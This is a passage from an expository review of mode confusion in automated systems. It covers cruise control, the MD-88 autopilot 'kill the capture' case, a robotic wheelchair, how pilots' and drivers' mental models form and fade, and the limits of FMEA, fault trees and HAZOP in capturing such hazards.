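Drawing the state machine makes some mismatches visible. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, analysed an incident that happened to Degani. On a rainy night he set his car's cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. He took his foot off the pedal on the exit ramp, expecting to coast. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car surged into an empty intersection.

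The two researchers divided control of the car's speed into five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. The switches looked the same when the cruise control was merely on and when it was engaged but overridden by the driver's foot. Even with a complete and accurate model of the system, a driver who did not remember setting a speed could not tell whether, after lifting that foot, the car would keep slowing down or the cruise control would take over again at 40. Degani's lapse of memory was a case of wrong processing, but the design gave him no way other than memory to tell the two states apart.

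Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann later made the comparison more systematic. They drew separate diagrams of the machine and the user's model, combined them, and searched the combination for three kinds of bad state. Roughly, in an error state the machine's mode differs from the mode in the user's model. In a blocking state the machine can make a change that is missing from the user's model, and in an augmenting state the user's model contains a change that the machine will not make. According to Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, they found that an autopilot then in use could leave a pilot unable to predict accurately what certain actions would do. Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* proposed a formal procedure for generating the interface and the user manual, rather than checking an existing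 design.

For larger designs, a model checker can do the searching. This program starts from an initial state, tries every possible event, repeats this from each new state it reaches, and stops when it finds no more. It tests a given condition as it goes and, if the condition fails, prints the sequence of events that led to the failure.

Rushby used a program of this kind, Murφ, on the "kill the capture" case. He described the autopilot with only two variables, the pitch mode and whether the level-off was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot believed that the aircraft would stop at the chosen altitude. The condition was that this belief should be true exactly when the level-off was armed or the autopilot was in altitude capture. In about a quarter of a second, the search found a sequence of three events that violated the condition: the pilot arms the level-off, the aircraft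 nears the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed. These are the essential events of the MD-88 incident.

The search revealed more about the repair that Leveson and Palmer had suggested, which was to keep the level-off armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made this change, the search found that a pilot who armed the level-off and then pressed altitude hold would disarm it without expecting to. After he corrected that, the search found a third problem. A pilot who pressed the arming button again during altitude capture would think the level-off was cancelled, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during capture, and the search then found no mismatch in any of the seven states it could reach. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other autopilot functions, but their analysis by hand had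 not identified the altitude hold problem. Rushby did not claim that his description matched the real MD-88, so these results show how the method works but provide little evidence about that aircraft.

Rushby also tried a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the level-off could flip at any time, and this produced many mismatches. He then added a light that was on whenever the level-off was armed, and had the pilot look at it before every action. After that, no pilot action began from a wrong belief. But Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens found that real pilots often do not look at the mode display. Rushby's description also treats looking and acting as a single step, so the autopilot cannot change modes between them. On the MD-88, the autopilot changed modes in the tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel.

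Butler and colleagues (1998) examined the flight guidance system of a civil aircraft with a theorem prover, a program for proving that a design has stated properties. They wrote the pilot's expectations as logical formulas and had no separate model of the pilot. Rushby objected that this allows only a simple picture of the user. A state machine can represent a pilot who arms the level-off and later cancels it, which is hard to capture in a formula such as "once armed, the aircraft will eventually reach the altitude and hold it". Butler and colleagues also proposed using their description of the system to drive a cockpit mock-up for training, with an extra display where pilots could watch the automation's internal transitions that a real cockpit hides.

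### The Bremen wheelchair

Bredereke and Lankenau applied their definition to Rolland, a powered wheelchair with sonar sensors and a laser range finder. The user steers with a joystick, and the software brakes for obstacles or steers round them. The switch to obstacle avoidance is an indirect mode transition. One consequence is that a user who holds the joystick forward during a detour may not notice it and would end up heading in a new direction. Rolland's designers had already dealt with this by making the software treat an unchanged joystick as a request for the original heading and steer back to it.

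Lankenau himself served as the user. He had driven the wheelchair extensively and could write his expectations directly in CSP. The two researchers first wrote down his mental model, then reconstructed the wheelchair's requirements from the source code because no requirements document existed. A full comparison would have involved far too many states, so they grouped values. Speeds from 42 centimetres per second backwards to 84 forwards, for example, became "standstill", "slow" and "fast". Even so, a single check could involve about 100,000 states.

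They found three mismatches. They found the first before running any search, when they had to write down what a user can see. When the wheelchair drives through a curve, its back swings out and may come close to an obstacle behind the user's head. The avoidance software then brakes, and a user who sees only a distant obstacle ahead cannot tell why. They recommended a light to show when the software was active.

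The search then found two mismatches that were new to Bredereke and Lankenau. Users feel the joystick at once but notice the wheelchair's movement slightly later, so they can give a second command before perceiving any response to the first. This hardly matters at 6 kilometres per hour, and Bredereke and Lankenau assumed that the senses were fast enough.

The other mismatch concerned the steering. Although Lankenau knew the wheelchair as well as anyone and had read its code, he believed that the steering returned to straight ahead whenever the wheelchair stopped, and that he could not turn the wheels until it moved again. In fact, he could turn them while it was stopped. A user with this belief would start to steer only after setting off, which makes the curve wider, and might hit an obstacle that the wheelchair could have avoided.

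After these corrections, the search proved that no mismatches remained between the two simplified descriptions. But the researchers had removed the vision and steering mismatches by changing the description of the user, giving him correct knowledge of his blind spot and refreshing his memory of how the steering worked. The proof therefore does not cover a different user, who would come to the same wheelchair without these corrections.

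### Must the two models be equivalent?

Most researchers who used model checkers required the machine and the mental model to be equivalent, so that each refines the other. Degani and Heymann wrote that the two should "march in synchronization". Bredereke and Lankenau consider this stricter than necessary. A caller who knows that either a ringing tone or a busy tone may come is surprised by neither. The caller's model allows more than the phone will do on any one occasion, so the two are not equivalent, but the phone refines the model. Bredereke and Lankenau suspect that other researchers insisted on equivalence partly because of their tools, since only one program, FDR, could check for failures refinement.

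Degani and his colleagues tested for equivalence partly because of their tools, but also because they believed that a user who cannot anticipate what a machine will do next is liable to confusion and error. Degani and Heymann also wanted to construct the smallest mental model that is safe to use, and Bredereke and Lankenau accept that equivalence is the right test for that purpose.

The weaker test passes some bad designs. Suppose a pilot believes that the autopilot might do anything. Every autopilot refines that belief, so the pilot can never be confused in Bredereke and Lankenau's sense, but this pilot has no mode awareness and could not use the autopilot safely. The cruise control raises a milder form of the same problem. A driver who knew that the car might or might not speed up on the exit ramp would pass the refinement test but would still need to know which it would do. Bredereke and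 Lankenau reply that such uncertainty causes trouble only indirectly, when a user has too many possibilities to keep in mind, and they recommend making machines as predictable as possible for that reason. Their test is therefore a minimum, and a designer who relies on it also has to ask whether the user's expectations are definite enough to act on.

### Where the mental model comes from

All of these comparisons except Butler's need a written mental model. Researchers can derive one from interviews, observation or training material, but each source has drawbacks, and people may not act on what they believe. Lankenau's model came from what he and Bredereke called a "naive user interview" with an expert, so it could not be used to find beginners' mistakes.

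Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, argued that most of the automation surprises in the literature come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model can represent them accurately, rather than from one operator's peculiar misunderstanding. If so, an analyst can use a generic mental model instead of any particular pilot's, and build it from the manual, the visible switches and displays, and the expectation that the machine follows reasonably simple rules. He and his colleagues had tried this on the autopilots of the MD-88, the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. Each time, a generic model led them to surprises that pilots had already reported.

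This is a good argument for a design like Degani's cruise control, where the interface hides the one fact the driver needs. It fits the MD-88 less well. Rushby attributed the trouble in all three autopilots to changes that were invisible at the interface, but on the MD-88 the arm window did go blank. About half the pilots questioned by Mauro and colleagues could also explain a similar failure to level off, which suggests that some of them could form an accurate model. The three autopilots are also a selected group, since Rushby was looking for flaws that were already known. He recognized that predicting flaws in a design nobody had flown would be harder.

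The comparison also assumes that the mental model stays the same, which Bredereke and Lankenau call a "rather strong" assumption. Users learn and forget, and at any given moment they work from only part of what they know. In principle, each change requires a new check. To address this, Rushby proposed checking a design twice, first against the model that training should produce and then against a simpler one. A program would create the simpler model by removing rarely used rules and merging similar ones, as experience tends to do. Designers would change the design until it passed both checks. Lankenau's belief about the steering seems to come from this kind of simplification, so the second check might have caught it. In 2001, however, the program was still only an idea.

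Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson raised a more basic objection, doubting that removing mode confusions would by itself do much to reduce crashes. They argued that automation surprises involve more than a slip of perception and also come from a gap in the user's knowledge of the task. People who believe that a system is in a certain mode tend to notice what confirms the belief and miss what contradicts it. Bredereke and Lankenau answered that their definition already covers this as wrong observation for psychological reasons. That answers the objection to the definition, but searching a design for mode confusions would still require a written account of what a person fails to notice in each mode. Bredereke and Lankenau agreed that this would be difficult to obtain, and advised designers to fix problems of perception first and verify the rest afterwards. Such an account would have been the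 important part of the search at Strasbourg, where the captain saw the speed rising and apparently never questioned the descent.

Some later work has tried to model the user in more detail, and other work has tried to do without a user model. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines an exhaustive search with simulated pilots. The search covers every sequence of events but uses a crude model of the pilot, while a simulation can use a more realistic model but covers only some of the sequences.

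Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, searched a specification for ambiguities that would let two systems built to it behave differently, or would leave the driver poorly informed of the system's internal state. They found 23 transitions with more than one possible outcome and 52 that broke at least one of their rules for the interface. All 23 came from three ambiguities, so the counts exaggerate the number of separate problems. The counts also measure only opportunities for confusion, since no drivers took part.

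Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, observe that engineers can model a machine because they are designing it, and its surroundings because they know the field, but that human behaviour is considerably harder to formalize. They also note that safety analysis has traditionally included human operators only as a defence against hazards already identified, and they want analysts to model human "failure modes" as well, including mode confusion. This would at least give the user a place in the analysis. But if Rushby is right about the worst designs, a confused user may have understood the machine as well as its design allowed, and recording the confusion as a human failure would draw attention away from the design.

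## How do users' mental models form and change?

Users' mental models change as people learn, forget and take shortcuts, which makes it harder to search a design for mode confusion. Donald Norman saw this in people using calculators, text editors, digital watches and video recorders. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), he concluded that most people's understanding of their devices was surprisingly meagre and full of gaps. They forgot the details of devices they hadn't used for a while and mixed up similar ones. They also found it hard to "run" a model in their heads to predict what a device would do next.

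An inaccurate mental model can still be useful. Norman asked experienced users of three kinds of calculator to think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems. Only the basic four-function calculator needed clearing before a new problem, and it took two presses of the button. But people cleared every calculator, often with several presses, even if they knew this was not always necessary. The extra presses took almost no effort, and one rule for all calculators was easier to remember than a different rule for each. However, a person who always presses "clear" never finds out whether it makes a difference. The habit would also cause trouble with a button that turns something on with one press and off with the next.

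One woman wrote down her intermediate results because she was not sure whether her calculator's clear button would also erase its memory. She knew her mental model had a gap and worked around it. Some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator experiment did not know their models had gaps, so they could not take similar precautions.

### Long-term knowledge and working models

Bredereke and Lankenau distinguish the user's working model from long-term knowledge. The working model contains only what the user assumes is relevant to the task, and they cite experiments by Cañas and colleagues to support this.

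In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (1998), Denis Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, described how a pilot might build a mental model. In his example, a Boeing 737 is flying level at 6,000 feet in altitude hold mode when a controller asks the crew to descend to 4,000. The best mode for this is level change. The rule for entering it from level flight has three conditions: altitude hold is active, the altitude set on the panel differs from the current altitude, and the pilot presses the level change button. The first is already true, so the pilot can ignore it and just set 4,000 feet and press the button. This saves effort and works as long as the ignored conditions are true.

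Users can make errors even when their mental model includes what they need to know. *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments* describes errors called habit captures, in which a person fails to retrieve a relevant fact from memory and acts on a default assumption instead. For example, a driver may know that cruise control will not brake for a stopped lorry, but not think of it when a queue appears ahead. More teaching would do little for this driver, but a reminder at the right moment might help.

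### How rules fade and merge

Javaux wanted to predict, from the design of an autopilot, which parts of it pilots would fail to learn. He worked with the training department of the Belgian airline Sabena and listed the 44 rules by which the 737's autopilot enters and leaves four of its vertical modes. He estimated that the whole autopilot had more than a hundred rules, perhaps more than two hundred. The airline's operations manual was sometimes incomplete or wrong, so even a pilot who had studied it conscientiously would not have known all the rules. To find them, Javaux also had to use a maintenance manual, simulator sessions, and interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer.

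Javaux first tried to measure how complicated each rule was by the average number of conditions a pilot must check before knowing whether the rule applies. If a rule has three conditions that must all be true, and each is as likely to be true as false, the pilot always checks the first condition, checks the second condition half the time and checks the third a quarter of the time, which averages 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 checks. The highest scores went to rules known to give pilots trouble, but Javaux concluded that the measure could not explain what pilots got wrong, and he turned to how often they encountered each rule and condition.

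He called his first mechanism *frequential simplification*, in which pilots forget a condition of a rule because it is nearly always true. On the 737, pressing the altitude hold button levels the aircraft unless the autopilot is following the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent to the runway. Pilots use the button several times in a normal flight but hardly ever on the glideslope, so they come to remember only that it levels the aircraft. If a controller then asks them to level off during the final approach, they may press it repeatedly without result. One way to make it work is to disconnect the autopilot, switch off both flight directors (which display steering guidance), re-engage the autopilot and only then press the button.

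Whole rules can fade in the same way. If a 737 in vertical speed mode slows to five knots below the speed the pilot selected, the autopilot switches to level change mode so that the aircraft can speed up again. This seldom happens, and some pilots did not know it could.

Some arithmetic shows how easily a pilot can miss a rare event. Suppose that an automatic mode change occurs on one flight in 200, at random, and that a pilot flies 120 times in six months. The chance of never meeting it is

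$$\left(1-\frac{1}{200}\right)^{120}\approx 0.55$$

In their first six months, about a third of such pilots would encounter the change exactly once, and only one in eight more than once. If they noticed only half of the changes, the proportion who had never seen one would rise from 55% to 74%. A pilot would need about 600 flights, or two and a half years at this rate, to have a 95% chance of encountering it. Yet a thousand such pilots would together encounter it about 600 times in the first six months, so an airline could have many reports of an event that most of its pilots had never seen.

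Training can distort these frequencies as well as correct them. Javaux describes a problem that Sarter and Woods found with abandoned take-offs on the 737-300. Pilots usually practise these at high speed, where they are most dangerous. Above 64 knots, pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disconnects the autothrottle. Below 64 knots it does not, and the levers move forward again if the pilot lets go of them. A pilot who has practised only at high speed has therefore learned a rule that fails below 64 knots.

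The second mechanism, *inferential simplification*, merges rules that look alike. A pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough on the 737's control column overrides any of the four modes that Javaux studied, so one general rule can safely replace four. Merging misleads pilots when one mode is an exception. The autopilot will capture a selected altitude from level change, vertical speed or take-off mode, and pilots naturally extend this rule to go-around mode, which climbs the aircraft away from an abandoned landing. But with two autopilots engaged, it captures the altitude from go-around mode only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the tail's trim is in a suitable position. Both conditions are usually met, and go-arounds are rare, so frequential simplification removes from pilots' mental models the conditions that might have reminded them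 of the exception. A pilot using the merged rule could then see the aircraft climb through the selected altitude, much as the MD-88 did.

Rushby proposed a program that would simplify mental models by imitating these two mechanisms. Javaux (2002), in *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems*, linked the mechanisms to implicit learning, in which people pick up regularities without trying.

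Javaux called his 1998 results preliminary. His frequencies came from interviews with instructors, some of whom rarely flew on the line. He predicted several misunderstandings that nobody had reported, and Sabena's instructors then confirmed them. This is better evidence than an explanation of errors already known, but it would be stronger if someone outside Sabena had confirmed the predictions, because Sabena's instructors had also supplied the frequencies.

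According to the theory, pilots will stop checking a condition that is nearly always true, so Javaux recommended making the display most noticeable when the condition is false. He also advised designers never to signal a change by removing something from the display, as the MD-88 did when "ALT" disappeared from its arm window. On the 737, a red light comes on when the trim is wrong for a level-off after a go-around. But the light is steady and at the edge of the pilot's vision, and the pilot is looking mostly at one display during this manoeuvre.

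### What pilots learn on the line

Because training leaves so much out, pilots are widely thought to learn a good deal about their autopilots while carrying passengers. Edwin Hutchins and Barbara Holder studied what pilots learn this way in a project for NASA at UC San Diego. In *What Pilots Learn about Autoflight While Flying on the Line* (2001), they reported that pilots new to the Airbus A320 appeared to understand its automation through a few simple models that their training had not covered. One was that the aircraft slows down if it climbs. The pilots had learned these models in earlier aircraft and used them to work out what the A320 was doing.

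*TrainingManagedDescentModes*, a document from the same project, gives an example of this going wrong. A pilot needed to get down sooner than planned and raised the target speed, apparently expecting a steeper descent. Instead, the engines spooled up and the aircraft descended no faster. The pilot's mental model was correct for a descent with the engines idling, in which an aircraft can gain speed only by lowering its nose, which steepens the descent. But this was a managed descent, in which the autopilot uses the aircraft's pitch to stay on a calculated path, so the extra speed had to come from the engines.

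The airline's training materials contained most of the ideas a pilot needed, but these were spread across several documents in an unhelpful order. The computer-based lesson on managed descents began almost immediately, before explaining a normal descent, with an aircraft that had flown past the point where it should have started down. Its example was a type of approach to Cairo that the pilots, who flew within the United States, would almost never make. The researchers rewrote the lesson around the idea of the descent path, hoping to reduce surprises.

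Hutchins (2007), in *Measuring Change in Pilots’ Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, examined how the pilots' understanding developed over 18 months. They first mastered the selected modes, in which the pilot sets a target such as a rate of descent. They took longer to learn the managed modes, in which the flight management system takes its targets from the programmed route, and their models of the more complex ones were still changing at the end. According to Hutchins's slides on the study (2012), they had not fully grasped the managed descent mode by then.

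The researchers interviewed 15 pilots in the first days of training, 14 after a few months on the line, 13 after about a year and seven after about 18 months. The interviews came to 336,000 words. Hutchins counted how often the pilots used 22 terms for the automation and compared the words they used alongside each term. He assumed that pilots talk more about what is prominent in their thinking, which is plausible, though they might also talk more about whatever happened on their last flight. The final results also rest on only seven pilots, who may not be typical of the original 15. Still, the results suggest that pilots can fly regularly for a year and a half without fully understanding an ordinary descent mode.

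### What drivers learn about cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a set distance from the car ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so a driver needs to know when to take over. In a simulator experiment published in 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems studied how drivers learn this. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes both this experiment and a later study on real roads.

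In the simulator, 51 drivers drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times within six weeks. They all used the same system, but three matched groups of 17 read different descriptions of it. The first group read a correct description, the second read one that left out the system's problems, and the third read one that warned of extra problems, which never occurred.

With experience, the other groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Trust rose steadily among drivers who had read the correct description, and it also rose, from a lower starting point, among those who had read the extra warnings. Drivers who had read the idealized description lost trust as they ran into the problems, and they did not regain it. The correctly informed drivers met the same problems without losing trust, so surprise evidently caused the loss.

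The over-warned drivers gradually forgot the problems that never occurred, which made their models more accurate. In the road study, which Beggiato and colleagues also published as *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning, trust and acceptance followed the power law of learning, under which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement, so most of the gain comes early. All three levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 kilometres and three and a half hours at the wheel. However, real limitations that the drivers had read about but not encountered tended to disappear from their mental models, so Beggiato recommended that cars periodically remind drivers of them.

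Both studies were small, and driving the same route each time limited the situations the drivers could encounter. The drivers also answered questions about the system repeatedly. If being asked about a limitation helps people remember it, ordinary drivers probably forget limitations faster than Beggiato's drivers did.

Drivers may learn less from months of ordinary use than from a short course. In a study published in 2022 by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, researchers followed new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control for six months. The owners' understanding improved but remained worse than that of drivers given brief but thorough training. About a tenth of the owners were highly confident despite a poor grasp of the system's limits. Beggiato's road study suggests that trained drivers would also forget some of what they learned, so the advantage measured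 soon after training may not fully last.

These beliefs seem to matter when the system fails. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) compared users of the system with non-users. They found that users' mental models affected how they reacted to a failure, but their trust in the system did not. The users' models were more accurate afterwards. With 26 participants, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

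More recent work has not settled how lasting the fading is. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, followed 16 people through a single simulated drive and measured trust, perceived risk and mental workload, but not beliefs about what the system could do, so their results don't test Beggiato's. In their model, drivers use the automation whenever their trust or workload is high enough or their perceived risk is low enough, with different thresholds for each person. For most participants, trust, perceived risk or both accounted for when they switched the automation on and off. So trust may influence whether people use a system even if, as Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found, it has little to do with how they react when the system fails.

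### Which errors experience corrects

Many wrong beliefs about automation go uncorrected. Experience can correct one only if the system does something that contradicts it, and the user then notices the contradiction and works out the reason for it.

| What the user believes | What the user sees | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The system can handle a common situation, but it cannot | The system fails | The user corrects the belief and may lose trust |
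| The system has a problem that does not exist | Nothing goes wrong | The belief fades, and the model improves |
| The system has a real but rare problem | Usually, nothing goes wrong | The belief fades, and the model gets worse |
| The system never changes mode in a certain way, but on rare occasions it does | Usually, no such change | The error remains |
| A general rule covers a case that is really an exception | The rule works almost every time | The error grows stronger |
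| A surprise had a certain cause, but it had another | The surprise itself | The user replaces one error with another |

A driver who never encounters the problem a warning describes cannot tell from experience alone whether the warning is false and can be forgotten, or true but about something rare. The driver has to learn this from somebody who knows how often the problem occurs across many drivers.

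The last row describes the MD-88 captain who said "it didn't arm". Pilots meet more surprises as they fly more hours, but they can seldom learn from the cockpit afterwards what happened. This may be partly why flight hours made no detectable difference in Mauro and colleagues' questionnaire. Experience with an earlier version of a system can even mislead a user if a software update has made a once-correct rule wrong.

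### How researchers find out what users believe

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly. Norman distinguished the user's mental model of a system from the researcher's model of that mental model, which can contain errors of its own. He thought researchers could find out what people really believe only through observation and experiments.

Interviews let people describe a system in their own words, including misunderstandings that the researcher would not have thought to ask about. However, they miss whatever people cannot put into words, which may be a lot if Javaux is right that much of this learning is implicit. An interview can also change how a person understands the system. The systems theorist Jay Forrester wrote in 1971, in a passage that *Mental Models Concepts* quotes, that a person's mental model can change even during a single conversation. A pilot who is asked to explain a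 descent mode may work out an explanation for the first time, so the researcher cannot assume that he relied on it in earlier flights.

Because everyone answers the same questions, researchers can use questionnaires to compare groups and follow changes over months, as Beggiato did. But drivers learn from a question such as "Does the system respond to stationary vehicles?" that stationary vehicles might be a problem. A driver who had never considered this may then answer correctly, and the researcher will record knowledge that played no part in how that person drove.

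Prediction tasks avoid asking people for explanations. *Finite-state Automata*, by Buchner and Funke, proposed studying how people learn to control systems that the researcher has described as state machines, and argued that such a description suggests systematic ways to test what people know. The researcher can name a mode and an input, ask what will happen next, and repeat this for other combinations. The answers can fill in a state machine directly, so this method comes closest to the comparisons that Rushby and others wanted to make. It is less suited to studying mode confusion because the researcher usually tells people which mode the system is in, so someone can answer every question correctly and still not know the mode in a real cockpit.

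Researchers can also ask people how similar modes are. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward did this with Boeing 757 and 767 pilots, in a study that UC San Diego summarizes. They found three groups who organized the vertical modes differently. Some pilots grouped modes by how they work, such as whether the autopilot uses pitch to control speed or to follow a path. Others grouped them by when a pilot would use them, such as in a climb or an approach. A single mental model would not represent all three groups well. But similarity ratings show only how pilots organize the modes, and two pilots who organize them alike may expect different results from pressing the same button.

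A researcher can also take the model from manuals and training courses. This takes little effort but yields only what users could have learned from those sources. When a 737 following its programmed vertical route levels off at an intermediate altitude, the display shows "ALT HOLD", which seems misleading because the programmed mode is still in control. Javaux's instructors knew this, but it was not in the operations manual, so a model taken from that manual would have missed it.

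Answering a researcher's question is a task, and people bring to mind the long-term knowledge that seems relevant to it. The working model they describe can therefore differ from the one they act on. Bredereke and Lankenau support the distinction between long-term knowledge and a working model by citing three experiments by Cañas and colleagues, with 115 participants in total. The experimenters gave users different tasks designed to draw out their knowledge, and reached conclusions about their mental models from the results. If users do assemble a model for each task, researchers should expect a questionnaire and a simulator to yield somewhat different models from the same person, and neither has to be a mistake. Some people may have two fairly separate understandings of one system, for example if they helped to design it and later used it.

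Watching what people do gives better evidence of the model they act on, but the same action can fit several beliefs. This is why the Strasbourg commission could not determine what the captain had thought he was setting.

Beggiato's simulator study combined observation with a questionnaire. Beggiato gave the drivers a visual side task and recorded how often they completed it, on the assumption that drivers who expect trouble will put such a task aside. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task when one of the system's limitations was about to matter. Drivers who had read the idealized description did less of it only after meeting the problem once. Those who had read about imaginary problems were already less watchful by their second drive, as those problems dropped out of their mental models. The drivers' questionnaire answers therefore agreed fairly well with their behavior, at least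 for groups. The measure is less certain for an individual, who might also put the task aside because the road ahead looks dangerous, whatever he or she believes about the cruise control.

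## Why is mode confusion hard to record in a hazard analysis?

The standard hazard analysis forms have no obvious place to record what a user believes, even when the analyst knows exactly what that is. The "Kill the capture" case is a good test of these forms because its mechanism is well understood. The captain turned the vertical speed wheel just after altitude capture had replaced the armed level-off, which left nothing to stop the climb.

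An analyst looking for this hazard in advance might have used FMEA, a fault tree or a HAZOP (hazard and operability) study. In a HAZOP study, a team goes through a process step by step and uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to think of ways each step could depart from the designers' intention. In a human-reliability analysis, the analyst divides a task into steps, considers what errors are possible at each, and often estimates how frequently people will make them.

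### "Kill the capture" in four methods

The entries below are ones that a competent analyst could plausibly have written.

| Method | Entry | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA of the equipment | None, since every component worked | Nothing | The whole incident |
| FMEA of human errors | Pilot turns the vertical speed wheel during altitude capture. Cause: did not notice the mode change | The action and its effect | Why a careful pilot would do this |
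| Fault tree | Altitude capture has begun AND the pilot selects vertical speed AND nobody notices the blank arm window | The combination of events | Their order, and what links them |
| HAZOP | "No" level-off at the assigned altitude | The missing protection | The fact that the autopilot removed it by design |
| Human-reliability estimate | Probability that a pilot selects vertical speed during altitude capture | How often it happens | The conditions that make it likely |

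*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) compares these methods and finds that all of them struggle with accidents in which nothing fails. The comparison is not neutral, because it comes from an MIT thesis that argues for STPA and was supervised by Leveson, who developed STPA. But the thesis's worked examples clearly show what analysts write down.

In an equipment FMEA, the analyst would ask what happens if altitude capture fails to engage, but on the MD-88 it engaged on time. Harrington notes that analysts consider each failure in every operating mode, so the FMEA can record the actual mode, but it has no column for the mode the user believes is active.

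Some analysts use a version of FMEA that lists human errors instead of component failures. The row for "kill the capture" would need a cause, and "did not notice the mode change" adds little to the fact that the pilot made the error. One of Harrington's examples, about officials choosing which manufacturers to audit, has the same weakness. The error is "evaluates incorrect date period" and the cause is "did not correctly set date parameters". In another row, an official overlooks an audit already under way because the display does not show it. This cause explains the error and suggests a remedy. The form can therefore record a useful explanation, but the analyst has to find it first. For the MD-88, an analyst who stopped at "did not notice" would probably have recommended checking the mode display before turning the wheel, but the captain had just checked it.

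A fault tree can show that several events had to coincide, but an ordinary AND gate does not record their order. The order was essential here, because selecting vertical speed before altitude capture would have left the level-off armed. The probabilities are also hard to combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots select vertical speed during altitude capture on one climb in 100, and that crews overlook a blank arm window one time in 100. If these events were independent, both would happen on one climb in 10,000. But a pilot who has just selected vertical speed sees the mode he asked for and has little reason to look further. If such pilots overlook the blank window half the time, both events happen on one climb in 200, which is fifty times as often. Stoll (2020), in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, traces this difficulty to the traditional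 methods' assumption that accidents result from combinations of independent random failures.

HAZOP comes closer, because "no level-off" is an obvious combination to try and somebody on the team might know that altitude capture disarms the level-off. But the team looks for departures from what the designers intended, and they intended this disarming, so the aircraft departed only from what the captain expected. Versions of HAZOP for human error add guide words such as "wrong selection made", which would describe the captain's action without explaining why it seemed right to him.

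A human-reliability estimate averages over situations, so it can hide why an error happens. Suppose that one turn of the wheel in 500 comes just after altitude capture has begun, and that every pilot who turns it then loses the level-off. The error rate is 0.002, the same as for a pilot who makes random slips on one turn in 500. Practice might reduce the random slips, but the first problem calls for a change to the autopilot. Harrington argues more generally that people's decisions are not random and depend on their situation.

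An analyst who already understands "kill the capture" can still write it into any of these documents, even if only as a long note. The methods are much less help to an analyst who has not yet thought of it.

### Two states, one of them in someone's head

Vertical speed mode is not hazardous in itself, and neither is believing that the autopilot is in flight path angle mode. The hazard is the combination. An analyst who wants to list such combinations soon has a great many. A system with ten modes has ten possible actual modes and ten possible believed modes, and in ten of the hundred pairs the two agree:

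$$10 \times 10 - 10 = 90$$

If the system has three groups of users, such as beginners, experienced users and people who have switched from a similar product, and four versions of its software are in service, each pair may need a separate judgement for each group and version:

$$90 \times 3 \times 4 = 1{,}080$$

Reviewing every pair of modes at five minutes each would take 90 hours, most of it spent on harmless pairs. A pair may be harmless because both modes respond the same way to anything the user is likely to do next, or because the difference is so obvious that the user immediately corrects their mistaken belief about which mode is active.

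However, the analyst cannot simply cross off the harmless pairs, because whether a pair is harmless depends on the situation. The pair at Strasbourg was probably harmless in level flight but deadly once the descent began. To sort the list, the analyst has to judge what the user will do next, in what circumstances, and how much time will remain to correct the mistake. Considering five possible inputs and six phases of flight for each of the 1,080 cases would raise the total to 32,400, which would take 2,700 hours at the same rate.

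Even this longer list could omit the case that matters. After the MD-88 captain turned the wheel, the pitch mode was vertical speed, as he believed. He was wrong only about whether the level-off was still armed. A table of actual and believed pitch modes would therefore put "kill the capture" among the ten pairs that agree. The table would also omit every user who knows the mode but misunderstands what it does.

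A model checker can easily search 32,400 cases, so the analyst does not have to consider every pair by hand. But someone must first decide which beliefs and which behaviour matter for safety.

It is also hard to establish which mode the operator believes the system is in, especially during design, when there may be no users to ask. Rushby's generic mental model is one answer. Another is to design systems so that the analyst doesn't need to know. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), a chapter applying Leveson's work to AI, lists three of her principles for this. Operators should have more than one way to keep the system safe, be able to act in small steps, and be able to see and reverse an error before it does serious harm. A warning that the MD-88 had no level-off armed, given well below 5,000 feet, would have helped whatever the captain believed. But an analyst would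 still have to think of a missing level-off as a danger before asking for the warning.

### Users differ, and they change after the analysis is finished

A single description of "the pilot" will not fit every pilot. Hutchins and his colleagues found three ways of organizing the same vertical modes among pilots of the same aircraft types. Designers could test a system on a varied sample of users, but the samples in aviation are small. When the FAA evaluates what training a new or modified aircraft requires, its tests usually involve two or three crews in addition to the agency's own pilots, according to Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review written for the FAA. If one crew in ten would make a particular error, the chance that three crews all avoid it is

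$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

The evaluators would need to test 29 crews for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Cardosi and colleagues also warn that professional test pilots are not the best guide to how ordinary pilots behave, because experts diagnose and solve problems differently.

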